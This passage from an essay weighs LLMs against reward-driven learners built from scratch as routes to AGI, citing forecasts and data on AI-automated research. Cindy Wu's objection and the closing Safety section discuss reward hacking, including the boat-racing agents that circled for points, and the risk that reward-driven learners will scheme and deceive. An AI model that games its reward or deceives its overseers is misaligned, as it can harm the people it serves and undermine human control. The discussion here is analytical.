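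AI companies have also handed much of their own research to AI. Patel cites METR, an independent organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to its use of AI. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over one summer, though this doesn't measure how much they achieved.

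"Well-scoped" is an important qualification, because someone has to decide what the task is and what would count as finishing it. Byrnes compared this help to angels. Language models need it less often now than in 2025, but they still need it.

The evidence on learning new skills is much less favourable to LLMs. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A new editor learns over several months which jokes Patel likes to keep and which pauses he wants to cut, and nobody writes most of this down. An LLM's enormous knowledge doesn't help much with learning these preferences. People also still master unfamiliar video games much faster than AI does. We would expect both shortcomings if LLMs needed a better learner beside them or in place of them, and they are a problem for anyone who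 thinks that current methods have already produced a general learner.

A forecast by the economist Ege Erdil could soon test this. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The amount of practice needed will matter as much as the result. If a system built on a language model beat a new game after two hours of play, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes and Sutton. Success after a million attempts would add little to what we learned from AlphaZero.

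### Why Patel changed his mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying a whole industry to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this made no sense if a human-like learner was close, because such a learner could pick up Excel at work, as people do.

By 13 November 2026 Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had raised his estimate of how much a narrow intelligence could do, but he hadn't come to believe that LLMs learn like people. He still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence and says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything.

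Patel argues that AI research is more like the mathematics AI does well than the mathematics it does badly. Mathematicians want to understand, so they often value a new concept more than a hundred settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can measure, for example by testing how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Progress in deep learning has also needed little new theory. Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's opinion that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas behind it were already known. A system that is very persistent and good at connecting ideas might find the next such design. Patel thinks automated research could make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

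Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A model trained to score well on a bad measure will learn to exploit that measure's faults. Patel answers that there are plenty of good measures that don't depend on how a system works, such as how fast it masters a new video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves.

He also points to a study he paid for, which compared the training data and network designs of 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic data, which took skill in AI research rather than in the subjects the data covered. If AI can do that work, that would partly answer Khurram Javed's question about who would generate the data if all the engineers went on holiday.

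The change of mind is stronger evidence that LLMs can be researchers than that they will be the final form of AGI. If an LLM invented a system that started from random weights, learned from experience and then surpassed the LLM, both Patel's forecast and Sutton's prediction that such systems will overtake LLMs could come true. Byrnes instead expects people to make the discovery, with LLMs as helpful tools, but says he isn't sure it matters who does. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that LLMs might one day invent a way to learn continually, but probably not soon.

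People who have seen the same evidence still disagree about the pace of AI progress. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI better than any human expert, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### No comparable result from scratch

By December 2026 no system that had learned from scratch had proved an important open conjecture, translated a large program or done an office job. AlphaZero and its relatives, which play games, are still the best examples of what such systems can do.

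This supports the practical case for pretrained models, which were the only kind of starting point that worked for building a capable system in 2026. It also counts against any hope that learning from scratch would overtake LLMs by now, though that was not among the forecasts above. Sutton's range starts in 2031. His company was less than five months old in early December, and Ineffable Intelligence had raised its money only in the spring.

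The two approaches haven't had equal resources. Alexander points out that leading companies won't risk much on new designs as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. Learning language from scratch therefore lacks results partly because few groups have tried it.

Byrnes thinks the absence is almost no evidence. He compares the AI he expects to AlphaZero, which had to learn to play as well as a good human but then needed little more to become superhuman. An LLM gets human knowledge early by imitation, whereas his system would look useless for most of its development. He thinks it might go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

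Suppose the chance of seeing nothing impressive by December 2026 was 95% if Byrnes is right and 100% if learning from scratch will never catch up. Someone who started with equal odds on the two should now give Byrnes about 49%. The lack of results therefore barely hurts his view, but it can't support it much either, since he expects little to show until shortly before AGI arrives, and his best evidence is still the human brain.

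### Safety

The choice between these approaches also affects safety. Marblestone told Transformer that models trained on a huge sample of human writing pick up values that are roughly normal, or close enough for developers to adjust. A system that learns only from reward starts without these values. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A system that pursued reward this way while managing a hospital could kill people. Marblestone thinks that by commercialising LLMs first, the world may have "dodged a bullet". Byrnes also expects reward-driven learners to be more dangerous than LLMs and much more prone to scheming and deception. He wrote in 2023 that he would be slightly less worried if LLMs were enough for transformative AI. If he is right that one graphics card would be enough, tens of thousands of people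 or groups could train such a learner, and governments would gain little by monitoring big data centres. However, the safety advantage of LLMs may shrink as developers use more RL, because more of the models' behaviour will then come from reward and less from human writing.
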